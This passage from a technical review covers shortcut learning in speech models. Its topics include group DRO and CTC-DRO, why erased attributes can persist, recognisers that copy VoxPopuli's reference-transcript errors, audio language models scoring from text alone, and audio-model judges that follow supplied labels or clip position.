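The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a small constant. After each multiplication, it rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight and so have more influence on the network's training.

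Group DRO works only if the groups' losses are comparable. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied speech recognisers that transcribe several languages, treating each language as a group. Their usual training loss, CTC, tends to be higher for longer recordings. The Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though the recogniser already transcribed it well. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error on the worst-performing language in 7 of 14 experiments and the average error in all 14.

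Their version, CTC-DRO, makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches with about the same total duration, and it slows the growth of weights that are already large by multiplying them by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\eta L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)$$

If two languages have fixed losses of 3 and 2, group DRO increases the first language's weight at every step until it has nearly all the weight. Under CTC-DRO with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights instead settle at 0.62 and 0.38.

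CTC-DRO lowered the error on the worst-performing language in all 14 experiments and had the lowest average error in 13. In one set of languages, the worst character error rate, which is like the WER but counts characters instead of words, fell from 90.0% to 57.5%. It was 84.6% without the equal-duration batches and 102.1% without the slower weights. The gains varied a lot, and in another set the worst error fell only from 33.2% to 32.2%.

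These results show that the method can help neglected groups, but not that it removes shortcuts in audio, because a language is not irrelevant detail. To use it against a shortcut, developers would define groups such as "bird with wind" and "bird without wind". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried this on non-audio data. In one artificial dataset, the model at first misclassified nearly all examples that broke the correlation. Group DRO corrected about half of them but lowered accuracy on the common groups.

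### Whether the detail is gone, and whether it should be

All of these remedies require someone to name the irrelevant detail in advance. Adversarial training needs training recordings labelled for it, anti-transfer needs a network that recognises it, and rebalancing and group DRO require knowing which recordings contain it. The discovery method can suggest a detail, such as laughter, but someone still has to find the clips that contain it. Removing one detail also leaves any other irrelevant details that nobody thought of.

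A classifier's failure to detect a detail in a representation is weak evidence that training has removed it. Srivastava and colleagues wanted a phone to turn speech into a representation that a remote server could transcribe but not use to identify the speaker. They trained the representation to defeat a classifier of 251 known speakers, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 2.5%. Then they trained a separate speaker verifier and tested it on new people. Ordinary training for transcription had raised the verifier's equal error rate (EER) from 5.72% on the original audio features to 23.07%, but training against the classifier lowered it to 19.56%, which means speakers had become easier to tell apart.

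They suggest that the adversarial classifier was too limited, or had learned from too few speakers, to remove what a verifier needs. Research on other data also shows that a limited classifier can miss information that remains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a method meant to hide an attribute from linear classifiers, using representations of face images. On new images, a linear classifier had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.55, close to guessing, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that earlier work had sometimes missed supposedly erased information because the classifiers used were hard to train. Before claiming that a detail is gone, a developer should therefore train several new classifiers of different kinds to detect it.

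Removing a detail can also make a model worse at its target task. In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the WER rose from 10.9% to 12.5%. Information about the speaker may help a recogniser interpret an unusual accent, and wind is weak evidence that a recording contains birds. Guizzo and colleagues give the example of the word "joy", which people usually say in a happy voice. An emotion recogniser that ignores words will miss that clue, although it will do better when someone says "joy" sadly.

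Keeping the detail but storing it separately may avoid some of this loss. Shamsaie and Modarressi's add-on made the representation slightly better at distinguishing voices. In their tests on real recordings of accented English, the word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the accent with the most errors and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the accent with the fewest.

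## Speech recognisers that reproduce a benchmark's transcripts

A speech recogniser can improve its word error rate (WER) by repeating the mistakes in a benchmark's reference transcripts. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested whether 11 openly available recognisers do this. They use the term *benchmark optimisation* for a gain in score that comes from peculiarities of the benchmark rather than from better transcription.

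They used two collections of English speech. VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament, and LibriSpeech contains audiobooks read by volunteers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) lists both among the test sets that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses for its public ranking of speech recognisers.

### Errors in the references

The references in *VoxPopuli* come from the European Parliament's own transcripts. Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) used a speech recogniser to match these transcripts to the audio and cut the speeches into clips of up to 20 seconds. They discarded a clip if the recogniser's output differed from the transcript by more than 20% of characters. This removed the worst mismatches but left many smaller ones.

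Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included hand-corrected references for 628 VoxPopuli clips in its benchmark *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). One original reference has "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". Using the corrected references lowered the average model's WER by 3.5 percentage points and that of OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 by 5.1 points. Only Google's Chirp 2 did worse, by 1.4 points, possibly because it had been reproducing the original mistakes.

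To find errors throughout the test set, Lebryk and colleagues had four of the recognisers transcribe it. They flagged an error only where all four agreed on a correction. This flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 40% of all clips and 3% of the reference words. The reference had a wrong word in 586 cases, a missing word in 441 and an extra word in 86. In the clips that Artificial Analysis had corrected, 93% of the flagged errors also appeared among the human corrections.

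The researchers then measured each recogniser's *copy rate*, the share of these errors for which it wrote the reference's version instead of what the speaker said. When measuring one of the four recognisers that had flagged the errors, the researchers used errors flagged by the other three, because its copy rate would otherwise have been zero by definition. The table also gives copy rates for the errors that human annotators found, and for new parliamentary recordings from June 2026, which no model could have trained on.

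| Recogniser | VoxPopuli, flagged errors | VoxPopuli, human-found errors | 2026 recordings, flagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 14% | 10% |
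| Voxtral | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Whisper | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The first six recognisers also had the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%. The other five had WERs of 6.5% or more.

Copy rates were at least about twice as high for the errors that humans found as for those that recognisers flagged. An error that four recognisers all flag is probably easy to hear, while the human corrections include harder ones. The human corrections also restore speakers' grammatical slips that the reference transcript had tidied up. A recogniser might tidy these too without having learned anything from the benchmark, so the errors flagged by recognisers are better evidence of copying.

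### How much copying is worth

Suppose a reference has 1,000 words and 30 errors. A recogniser that writes exactly what the speaker said will differ from it in 30 places, so its WER will be 3%. More generally, let $e$ be the recogniser's own mistakes as a share of the reference words, $q$ the share of words affected by reference errors, and $c$ the copy rate. Then

$$\text{WER} \approx e + q\,(1 - c)$$

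With $q = 3\%$ and no copying, even a perfect recogniser cannot score much below 3%. Copying 30% of the errors lowers that floor by 0.9 points, to 2.1%, and copying 18% lowers it by about 0.5 points. The worst of the six high-copying recognisers was 0.7 points ahead of the best of the other five, so copying could explain much of that lead.

The true floor may be higher than 3%. Whisper copied almost none of the flagged errors, and its WER fell by 5.1 points when it was scored against the corrected references, which suggests that those errors had added more than 3 points to its WER. None of the 11 recognisers scored close to 3% on the original references, so no one could have detected the copying from their WERs alone.

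### Silenced numbers

In another test, Lebryk and colleagues removed a word from the audio and checked whether the recogniser wrote it anyway. They chose numbers because these often can't be inferred from the surrounding words. Software located each number in the recording, and the researchers replaced it with silence, adding a 120-millisecond margin in case the boundaries were slightly wrong. They also silenced any repeats of the number in the clip.

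On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest recognisers wrote the exact missing number in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. Some of these must be guesses, since anyone could fill the gap in "the ___ days of the week". Several recognisers did only slightly worse on new audiobook recordings from 2026, which suggests that they did not need to have encountered the benchmark to recover many of the numbers.

To account for guesses based on the text, the researchers calculated what they call the *audio lift*:

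$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\ln P(w \mid a) - \ln P(w \mid a_0)\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the missing number as written in the reference, and $P$ is the probability that the recogniser assigns to it. The clip $a$ has only the number silenced, while $a_0$ is the same clip fully silenced. With both clips, the recogniser receives the surrounding words of the reference as text. Subtracting the score for $a_0$ removes the part of the recogniser's confidence that comes from those words alone. Dividing by $n$, the number of characters in $w$, makes long and short numbers comparable.

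Cohere-Transcribe had an average lift of 1.52 on the real VoxPopuli recordings. For a four-character number such as "2011", a lift of that size means the rest of the audio made the number $e^{4 \times 1.52} \approx 440$ times as likely. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the lift was 0.54, which would make the number about 9 times as likely.

A recogniser can get a positive lift from the words in the rest of the audio, including those after the gap, without using the sound of the benchmark. Whisper had a lift of 0.70 on the real recordings even though it copied the fewest reference errors. Comparing voices avoids this problem because the words stay the same. With the generic voice, Whisper's lift rose to 1.01, while Canary-Qwen's fell from 1.22 to 0.77. Something about the original recordings besides the words helped Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen fill the gaps.

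Results on hard-to-guess numbers provide further evidence that two of the recognisers were not just guessing from the text. The researchers used the recognisers' scores on silent audio to pick out the 62 of 92 VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to guess. Guesses should have succeeded less often on these, but Cohere-Transcribe recovered 36% of them, compared with 27% of all 92, and Canary-Qwen recovered 24%, compared with 14%. Moonshine recovered none of the hard numbers.

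### Spellings that sound the same

VoxPopuli's references write "Mr", while LibriSpeech's write "Mister". A recogniser can't hear the difference, so if it has one preferred spelling, it will use that spelling for both collections. The researchers measured how often each recogniser matched the spelling in each collection and took the lower figure as its *switch rate*:

$$s = \min\big(P(\text{Mr} \mid \text{VoxPopuli}),\; P(\text{Mister} \mid \text{LibriSpeech})\big)$$

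If a recogniser writes "Mr" for 95% of the VoxPopuli examples and "Mister" for 80% of the LibriSpeech ones, its switch rate is 80%. A recogniser that always writes "Mr" has a rate of zero, and one that chooses at random has a rate of at most about 50%. Six of the 11 recognisers were significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. The researchers also tested "any one" and "anyone", which both occur in LibriSpeech, and eight recognisers exceeded 50%.

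These results show that many recognisers adapt their spelling to the source, but not that they identify the source by its sound. They could instead infer it from the words, since a sentence about a draft budget is unlikely to come from an old novel, and old-fashioned wording could suggest the spelling "any one". Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), who reported an earlier version of these tests in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, also considered spelling a less severe form of benchmark optimisation. A transcript with "Mr" instead of "Mister" still records what the speaker said.

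### "Thank you, Mr President"

Speakers in the European Parliament often begin by thanking the president, but the VoxPopuli reference transcripts systematically leave the thanks out. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, examine one such clip in several voices. The speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" before complaining about a procedure, but the reference begins at "Mr President".

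The researchers used a speech synthesiser to make new versions of the full sentence, including the thanks. One imitated the original speaker, one imitated a parliamentary speaker recorded in 2026, and one used a generic voice.

| Version of the sentence | Recognisers that left out "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 of 11 |
| Imitation of the original speaker | 5 of 11 |
| Imitation of a 2026 parliamentary speaker | 1 of 11 |
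| Generic voice | 0 of 11 |

The six recognisers that left out the thanks on the original recording were the six with the highest copy rates. Parakeet included the words for the imitation of the original speaker, and only Phi-4 still left them out with the 2026 speaker's voice. All 11 can evidently transcribe "thank you", so the six did not leave it out simply because they couldn't recognise it. The synthesiser alone can't explain the results either, because it produced both the version that five recognisers got wrong and the version that all of them got right.

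Tests on many sentences gave a similar result. Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Granite-Speech and Parakeet copied 18% to 30% of the flagged errors on the original recordings, but less than 2% when a generic voice read the corrected text. They could still transcribe these words faithfully in other settings.

The contrast is weaker with the real 2026 recordings. Copy rates fell by a third or more for those same four recognisers, but only from 21% to 17% for Higgs-Audio, and they did not fall for Phi-4. They rose for Kimi-Audio, Voxtral, Whisper and Moonshine. The flagged errors in the new recordings may be harder to hear, which would make the two sets of rates difficult to compare directly, so the gap between the groups is more informative. The six high-copying recognisers' rates averaged 17 points higher than those of the other five on VoxPopuli, but only 4 points higher on the 2026 recordings.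 Most of the difference between the groups was therefore specific to the benchmark.

### Where the recogniser overrides the audio

A typical recogniser has an *encoder*, which turns the audio into a representation, and a *decoder*, which turns that representation into text. The encoder usually processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of one word can also contain information about the speaker, the room and the rest of the speech. Lebryk and colleagues tried several interventions to find out what triggers the copying and which part of the recogniser is responsible. The table gives the copy rates for three of these interventions.

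| Recogniser | Full clip | Cut to the phrase | Conversation added | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% | |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |

The researchers first cut each clip down to the disputed phrase and about one word on either side. This roughly halved the copy rates, so the recognisers could often transcribe the phrase correctly when the rest of the clip didn't interfere. Short fragments are hard to transcribe, so the cutting itself may have caused some of the remaining errors. Whisper's copy rate rose instead, from 2% to 5%.

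Adding unrelated conversation had a larger effect. When the researchers added eight seconds of it after the intact original clip, copy rates fell to between 3% and 6% for every high-copying recogniser except Granite-Speech. Adding eight seconds of VoxPopuli speech instead did not change copy rates, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

They also tried to bring the copying back by adding a piece of real VoxPopuli audio to synthetic versions of the sentences in the voices of 2026 parliamentary speakers. This raised the copy rate by 4 to 10 points compared with adding conversation for five of the six recognisers, with Granite-Speech again the exception. With generic voices, the increase was less than 2 points. VoxPopuli audio elsewhere in a clip can therefore trigger copying, but it has much less effect if the sentence itself is in an unrelated voice.

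To separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's, the researchers used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal representation with a part computed from different audio. They chose cases where the model transcribed the disputed phrase correctly when it heard only that phrase. They inserted the encoder's representation of the isolated phrase into its representation of the full clip, then let the decoder write the text.

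When the reference included a word that nobody had spoken, patching often removed it from the output, so the encoder's original representation of the phrase must have helped produce it. But when the reference left out a spoken word, patching did not restore it, which suggests that the decoder was omitting the word despite having a faithful representation of it.

Further tests on the missing "thank you" support this explanation. Phi-4 always omitted the words when it transcribed the full clips in these tests. It included them 89% of the time when the researchers restricted the decoder's attention to the part of the representation that covered the greeting, and 61% of the time when they asked for a Spanish translation of the whole clip. The encoder had therefore kept the information, and the decoder was omitting it from the English transcript. Cohere-Transcribe included the words only 26% of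 the time when the researchers restricted its decoder's attention, compared with 94% when they cut the audio itself to the greeting, so its encoder probably contributes to the omission too.

The last intervention was *steering*, which changes a network's internal representation along a chosen direction. The researchers took 22 recordings from the 2026 Parliament and made two versions of each, one followed by VoxPopuli audio and the other by an audiobook. They averaged the encoder's representation of the original part of the recording, $h$, in each version, and subtracted one average from the other:

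$$d = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \left( h_i^\text{VoxPopuli} - h_i^\text{audiobook} \right)$$

The direction $d$ captures how nearby VoxPopuli audio changes the encoder's representation of the same speech. Removing it from one layer of the encoder nearly eliminated copying in Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, and reduced it in Granite-Speech. Adding it to speech in generic voices raised the copy rate from about 1% to 10.5% for Canary-Qwen, and by smaller amounts for the other three. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The method had no effect on Phi-4. On Higgs-Audio, strengths that might have worked damaged the transcripts in general.

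Removing the direction also made the recognisers' WERs worse against the original references but improved them by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. The improvement across the whole of VoxPopuli would be smaller, because every test clip contained at least one flagged error. The result still shows that these recognisers got better benchmark scores by losing some accuracy on the target task.

### What the recognisers learned in training

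The interventions show how the recognisers behave after training, but not how they came to behave that way. They may have memorised the test clips, and Ayllon and colleagues interpreted some of their results as "audio-level memorization". Speech networks can memorise recordings. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) replaced people's names with noise or silence. Their network supplied the exact name for about 1% to 3% of clips from its training data, but never for clips it had not encountered.

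However, in the later study by Lebryk and colleagues, copying largely persisted when a synthesiser read the sentences in the voice of a different speaker from the VoxPopuli test set. Those recordings were new, so memorising particular recordings can't explain all of the copying. The recognisers must have responded to something more general, though they could still have memorised the text.

Training on the test speakers' voices does not seem to explain the copying either. Wang and colleagues designed VoxPopuli so that no speaker would appear in both the training and test sets, but in the version on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. If familiar voices were the cause, copying should have been more common for those speakers, but the high-copying recognisers copied 22% of errors for them and 26% for the other speakers.

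Many newer recognisers use a large language model as their decoder, and that model may have been trained on the test sentences. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found that the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, contains the source books for nearly two-thirds of LibriSpeech's development and test sentences. They trained language models with and without such books and built speech recognisers from them. The recognisers whose language models had been trained on the test sentences gave those sentences higher probabilities, but made about as many errors as the others. A language model's exposure to the text also can't explain why a recogniser copies a mistake when one voice speaks the words but not when another does. Two of the six high-copying recognisers, Cohere-Transcribe and Parakeet, don't have a language model of this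 kind.

Much of the copying most plausibly comes from the recognisers having learned a house style. VoxPopuli's training and test transcripts come from the same source, so a recogniser trained on the former could learn that speeches with this sound begin "Mr President" without being trained on a test clip. NVIDIA's *canary qwen 2.5b* (2025), the description published with Canary-Qwen, lists VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech among the model's datasets. The amount of other training data may also matter, because a single collection's habits would have less influence on a recogniser trained on more audio. According to Lebryk and colleagues, most of the high-copying recognisers learned from less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR, which copied much less, learned from 40 million.

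Learning a house style is different from training on the test set, although both can improve a benchmark score. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a Swiss German example of each. The developer of one published system had included a test set in its training data. The developers of another trained it on Swiss radio broadcasts and reported a WER of 17.1% on other clips from the same corpus, which had the same recording conditions and transcription conventions. They had kept the test clips out of the training data, but their score does not show how well the system would handle other recordings or conventions.

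A recogniser couldn't infer from house style that a silenced year is 2011. Some memory of the benchmark's content seems likely, at least in Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen, the only two recognisers that recovered significantly more silenced numbers from the real VoxPopuli recordings than from the same sentences in the voices of 2026 speakers. The case for memorised content is therefore much narrower than the case for copied conventions.

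### The authors' interests and the leaderboard's response

The lead researchers work for Hume AI, which develops voice AI and publishes its own benchmark. They recommend that developers report results on private test sets, a recommendation that favours benchmarks like Hume's. Hugging Face's Eric Bezzam, who helps run the leaderboard, co-wrote the article about the findings. However, none of the 11 recognisers is Hume's, and the researchers have published their code. The hand-corrected references from Artificial Analysis are also outside evidence that VoxPopuli contains many errors, though that company promotes a private test set too.

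Lebryk and colleagues report that Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" page to the leaderboard. The page shows how often each recogniser reproduces VoxPopuli's reference errors and how reliably it switches spelling to match the public test sets, but it omits the silenced-number test. These measures supplement the private test sets that Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced in May.

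Developers could also train for the new measures. To do better on the reference errors, a recogniser has to write what the speaker said, at least in those clips. But it could get a perfect result on the spelling test by always writing "Mr", even if it still recognised the benchmark and copied its other mistakes.

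## Audio language models that answer from the text

Some speech recognisers can write a number even when researchers have silenced it in the recording. An audio language model has more to guess from, because it also receives a written question and often a list of possible answers.

Most audio language models have three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into a representation. A small network called a projector converts this representation into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. A pretrained language model then takes these vectors and the question as input and writes the answer. Audio Flamingo 3, for example, uses the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its language model. A few newer systems, such as Gemma-4 12B, have no separate encoder and project pieces of the waveform directly into the language model.

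Training usually raises the probability of the correct answer $y$ given the recording $x$ and the question $q$, which is the same as lowering

$$L = -\ln P(y \mid x, q)$$

The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an objective of this form, with a second term for questions that have no audio. The objective does not require the model to base its probabilities on the recording. At the start of training, the language model can already interpret the question but has not yet learned what the audio vectors mean, so the easiest way for it to improve is probably to use the text.

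This may leave little for the audio to add. Suppose a question has four options. A model with no information gives each one a probability of 25%, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the wording alone lets it give the right answer 80%, the loss drops to 0.22, and using the audio perfectly would save only that last 0.22. Across a dataset, the most that audio can save on average is

$$I(Y; X \mid Q) = H(Y \mid Q) - H(Y \mid X, Q)$$

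where the first term is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and the second is the uncertainty given both the question and the recording. One benchmark question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, so its recording can save almost nothing.

### Scores without audio

That question comes from MMAU, one of three benchmarks that Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested with and without recordings. They define *text prior* as the extent to which a model can solve a benchmark from text and general knowledge alone, and *audio reliance* as how much its performance depends on the audio. They measure text prior by the share of a model's accuracy that survives when it gets no audio:

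$$R_\text{TP} = \frac{\text{Acc}_\text{none}}{\text{Acc}_\text{full}}$$

They tested eight models on MMAU, which covers speech, music and other sounds, on MMAR, which adds mixtures of these, and on the multiple-choice questions in MMAU-Pro. They also tested each system's language model as it was before audio training. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Original language model | Share kept without audio |
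|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 65.1% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 60.5% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 72.1% |

Without audio, the models did better than the language models they were built from, so audio training seems to have taught them something about how such questions are written. The models varied widely. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 kept 81% of its accuracy without audio, and DeSTA-2.5 kept 43%.

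Models with no audio training also score well above random choice on some of these benchmarks. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, gave three text-only models the questions and options without the recordings. The best, Gemma-3-27B, scored 48.3% on MMAU, against 25.7% for random choice. Qwen-Audio-Chat, an older audio model, had scored 43.1% with the recordings. On MMSU, a speech benchmark, the text-only models scored 38% to 39%, against 25.4% for random choice. On MMAR they scored 32% to 36%, close to the 33.0% for random choice.

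López and colleagues also kept the recordings fixed and reworded the options without changing their meaning, which usually made the options longer. Rewording only the wrong options lowered Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on MMAU from 63.0% to as low as 27.1%, while rewording only the right answer raised it to as high as 78.2%. A preference for longer options would explain both changes. The other three audio models also did worse with reworded wrong options, and two of them did better with reworded right answers.

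Foo and colleagues measured how much models rely on audio by cutting each recording into two to five equal pieces and testing the models on each piece separately. With half a recording, the models kept 65% of the improvement they got from audio on MMAU's speech questions, 82% on its sound questions and 93% on its music questions. Many questions therefore need only part of the recording.

They also claim that, among questions a model answered correctly only with audio, just 3.0% to 4.2% required the whole recording. They counted a question as answerable from a fragment if any piece led to the right answer, which gives a model several chances to guess. Independent guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 76% of the time with five pieces, and 98% of the time with all 14 pieces from the different ways of cutting the recording. The low percentage is therefore weak evidence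 of how many questions need the whole recording.

### Subtracting chance

Guessing also inflates the share of accuracy that survives without audio. Consider a model that scores 75% with audio and 25% without it on four-option questions. The text has given it no help, yet the ratio suggests that a third of its performance comes from text. Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both scores corrects this:

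$$R_\text{adj} = \frac{\text{Acc}_\text{none} - c}{\text{Acc}_\text{full} - c}$$

*MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 46,701 questions about medical audio, such as coughs, heart sounds and consultations. Its multiple-choice questions have ten options, so random guessing would score 10% on them.

| Model | With audio | Without audio | Share kept | Share kept above 10% |
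|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.5% | 38.1% | 63% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.8% | 30.8% | 72% | 63% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.1% | 21.0% | 87% | 78% |

The last column is approximate because about 15% of the questions are open-ended and have no clear chance level. Another language model grades those answers partly on relevance and clarity, so a wrong answer can still earn points.

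Comparing scores within a single category avoids this problem. On multiple-choice questions about speech, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 10.7% with audio and 9.2% without it. The model was guessing both times, so its simple ratio of 86% is not evidence of a strong text prior. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.6% with audio and 30.4% without it on the same questions, so it kept 46% of its accuracy by the simple ratio and 36% after subtracting chance.

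On the 9,729 questions about heart sounds, Gemini did slightly better without the recordings (51.2%) than with them (47.2%). Qwen2.5-Omni also improved without them, from 33.8% to 42.5%. Rajgarhia and colleagues had tried to write questions that medical knowledge alone could not answer, but both models' scores without the recordings are far above the 10% expected from guessing. One sample question asks when in the heartbeat an abnormal sound occurs, and a model could do well by choosing the most common type of murmur.

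Subtracting chance also lowers the share of accuracy that models keep in Foo and colleagues' results, to about 45% on MMAU and 42% on MMAU-Pro. For MMAR, Foo and colleagues assume a chance level of 25%, but 17% of its questions have only two options, which raises chance to about 29.3%. With that correction, the models kept about 18% of their above-chance accuracy, so MMAR has a much weaker text prior than the original 60.5% suggests.

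### Omitting the audio and supplying silence

Some researchers replace the recording with silence instead of leaving it out. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, gave five audio models 30 seconds of silence with each question. The models averaged 49.8% on MMAU, about 36% on MMAR and 37.8% on MMSU.

Even silence can change an audio language model's answer to a written question. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added five seconds of silence to written questions that needed no audio. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 78.8% to 76.3%, but 15.7% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With random noise instead of silence, 16.6% changed in this way. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

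Removing the audio and replacing it with silence can give quite different results for the same model. On MMAR, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 41.3% without audio in Foo and colleagues' experiments and 32.4% with silence in He and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2-Audio instead scored higher with silence (33.1%) than without audio (26.0%). The two teams may also have scored answers differently, but on MMAU their results for these models differed by less than one percentage point.

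One drawback of leaving out the audio is that a model may refuse to answer. On *ESCUCHA*, a Spanish benchmark by López, Ayala and colleagues (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 23.8% without audio, about the same as guessing, because it refused 53% of the questions. A much smaller text-only model, Qwen3-4B, scored 41.0%. Refusing to describe a missing recording is sensible, but it hides how many questions can be answered from the text alone. Researchers measuring a benchmark's text prior should therefore instruct the models to guess.

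### Audio models as judges of speech

Researchers increasingly use audio language models to judge speech, for example by naming the speaker's emotion or choosing the more natural of two clips. Developers can also use these judgements as rewards when training speech synthesisers. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested six such models under three protocols.

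The first protocol gives the judge a written description of the clip, including a transcript, acoustic measurements and a label from a specialist classifier. In the hardest version, the researchers also supply the audio but make the label wrong. The table compares accuracy in this version with accuracy from the audio alone. The judge chooses from eight emotions or four languages, so guessing would score 0.125 on emotion and 0.25 on language.

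| Judge | Emotion: audio alone | Emotion: wrong label added | Language: audio alone | Language: wrong label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Voxtral-Small | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

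Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they cannot check it against the audio. The emotion results fit this explanation, but the language results are weaker evidence for it because the transcript also reveals the language. Given the wrong label and no audio, five of the six judges still identified the language at least 80% of the time.

The second protocol is a better test because it supplies the audio and a label but no transcript. Gemini-3-Flash never followed a wrong language label, but it followed a wrong emotion label in 58% to 85% of cases, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. GPT-Audio followed 45% of wrong emotion labels when they came after the question and 99% when they appeared as a hint in the marking instructions.

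In the third protocol, the judge compares two clips, first in one order and then in the other. If it picks the first clip both times, its choice has followed the position instead of the sound. The *position-lock rate* is how often a judge picks the same position in both orders:

$$\ell = P\big(\text{ans}(AB) = \text{ans}(BA)\big)$$

A judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%, so only higher rates show a preference for a position. With the two clips joined into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had a rate of 100% on all four tasks, so it never based a choice on the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 had a rate of 100% when asked which clip was cleaner, but only 10% when asked which was more emotional. Gemini-3-Flash was the most reliable, with rates from 5% to 42%, but its rate for comparing speakers rose from 17% to 100% when it received the clips as separate files. A judge that is reliable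 on one task or input format may therefore fail on another.

### When using context is legitimate

A judge is entitled to use reliable context. The emotion classifier in these experiments was right 80% of the time, more often than any of the judges working from audio alone. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash, which was right 47% of the time, disagrees with the classifier. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other emotions, the odds that the classifier is the one that is right are

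$$\frac{0.80 \times (1 - 0.47)}{(1 - 0.80) \times 0.47} \approx 4.5$$

Even Audio Flamingo 3, with an accuracy of 0.68, should follow the classifier's label at odds of about 2 to 1. Following the label is therefore reasonable, but an experiment in which the label is always wrong penalises models for doing so. Similarly, someone who asks what made a mooing sound wants the answer "a cow", however the model arrives at it.

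But a judge that always follows the classifier's label adds no information beyond that label, and its agreement with human listeners is no evidence that it used the audio. This matters most when the label is likely to be wrong, such as with an unusual voice. To get an independent check on the classifier, a developer should withhold its label from the judge.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the sound by keeping the words fixed and changing the sound so that the correct answer changes. For example, they could record someone saying "I am so happy" sincerely and then sarcastically, and ask the model about the speaker's mood each time. A model that relies only on the words will give the same answer both times, so at least one will be wrong. The model's answer should also stay the same after a change that doesn't matter, such as using a different microphone.

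*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could recognise pain from the voice when the sentence was neutral. All of them performed at chance. Kimi-Audio scored 50.0% on these sentences and 89.1% when the words expressed pain. Most models answered "no pain" to nearly every neutral sentence, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the clips without pain.

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured what a recording contributes beyond its words, using existing benchmark questions. They had a speech synthesiser read each recording's transcript aloud, which kept the words but replaced the voice and removed the background. They then calculated two *recording gains*:

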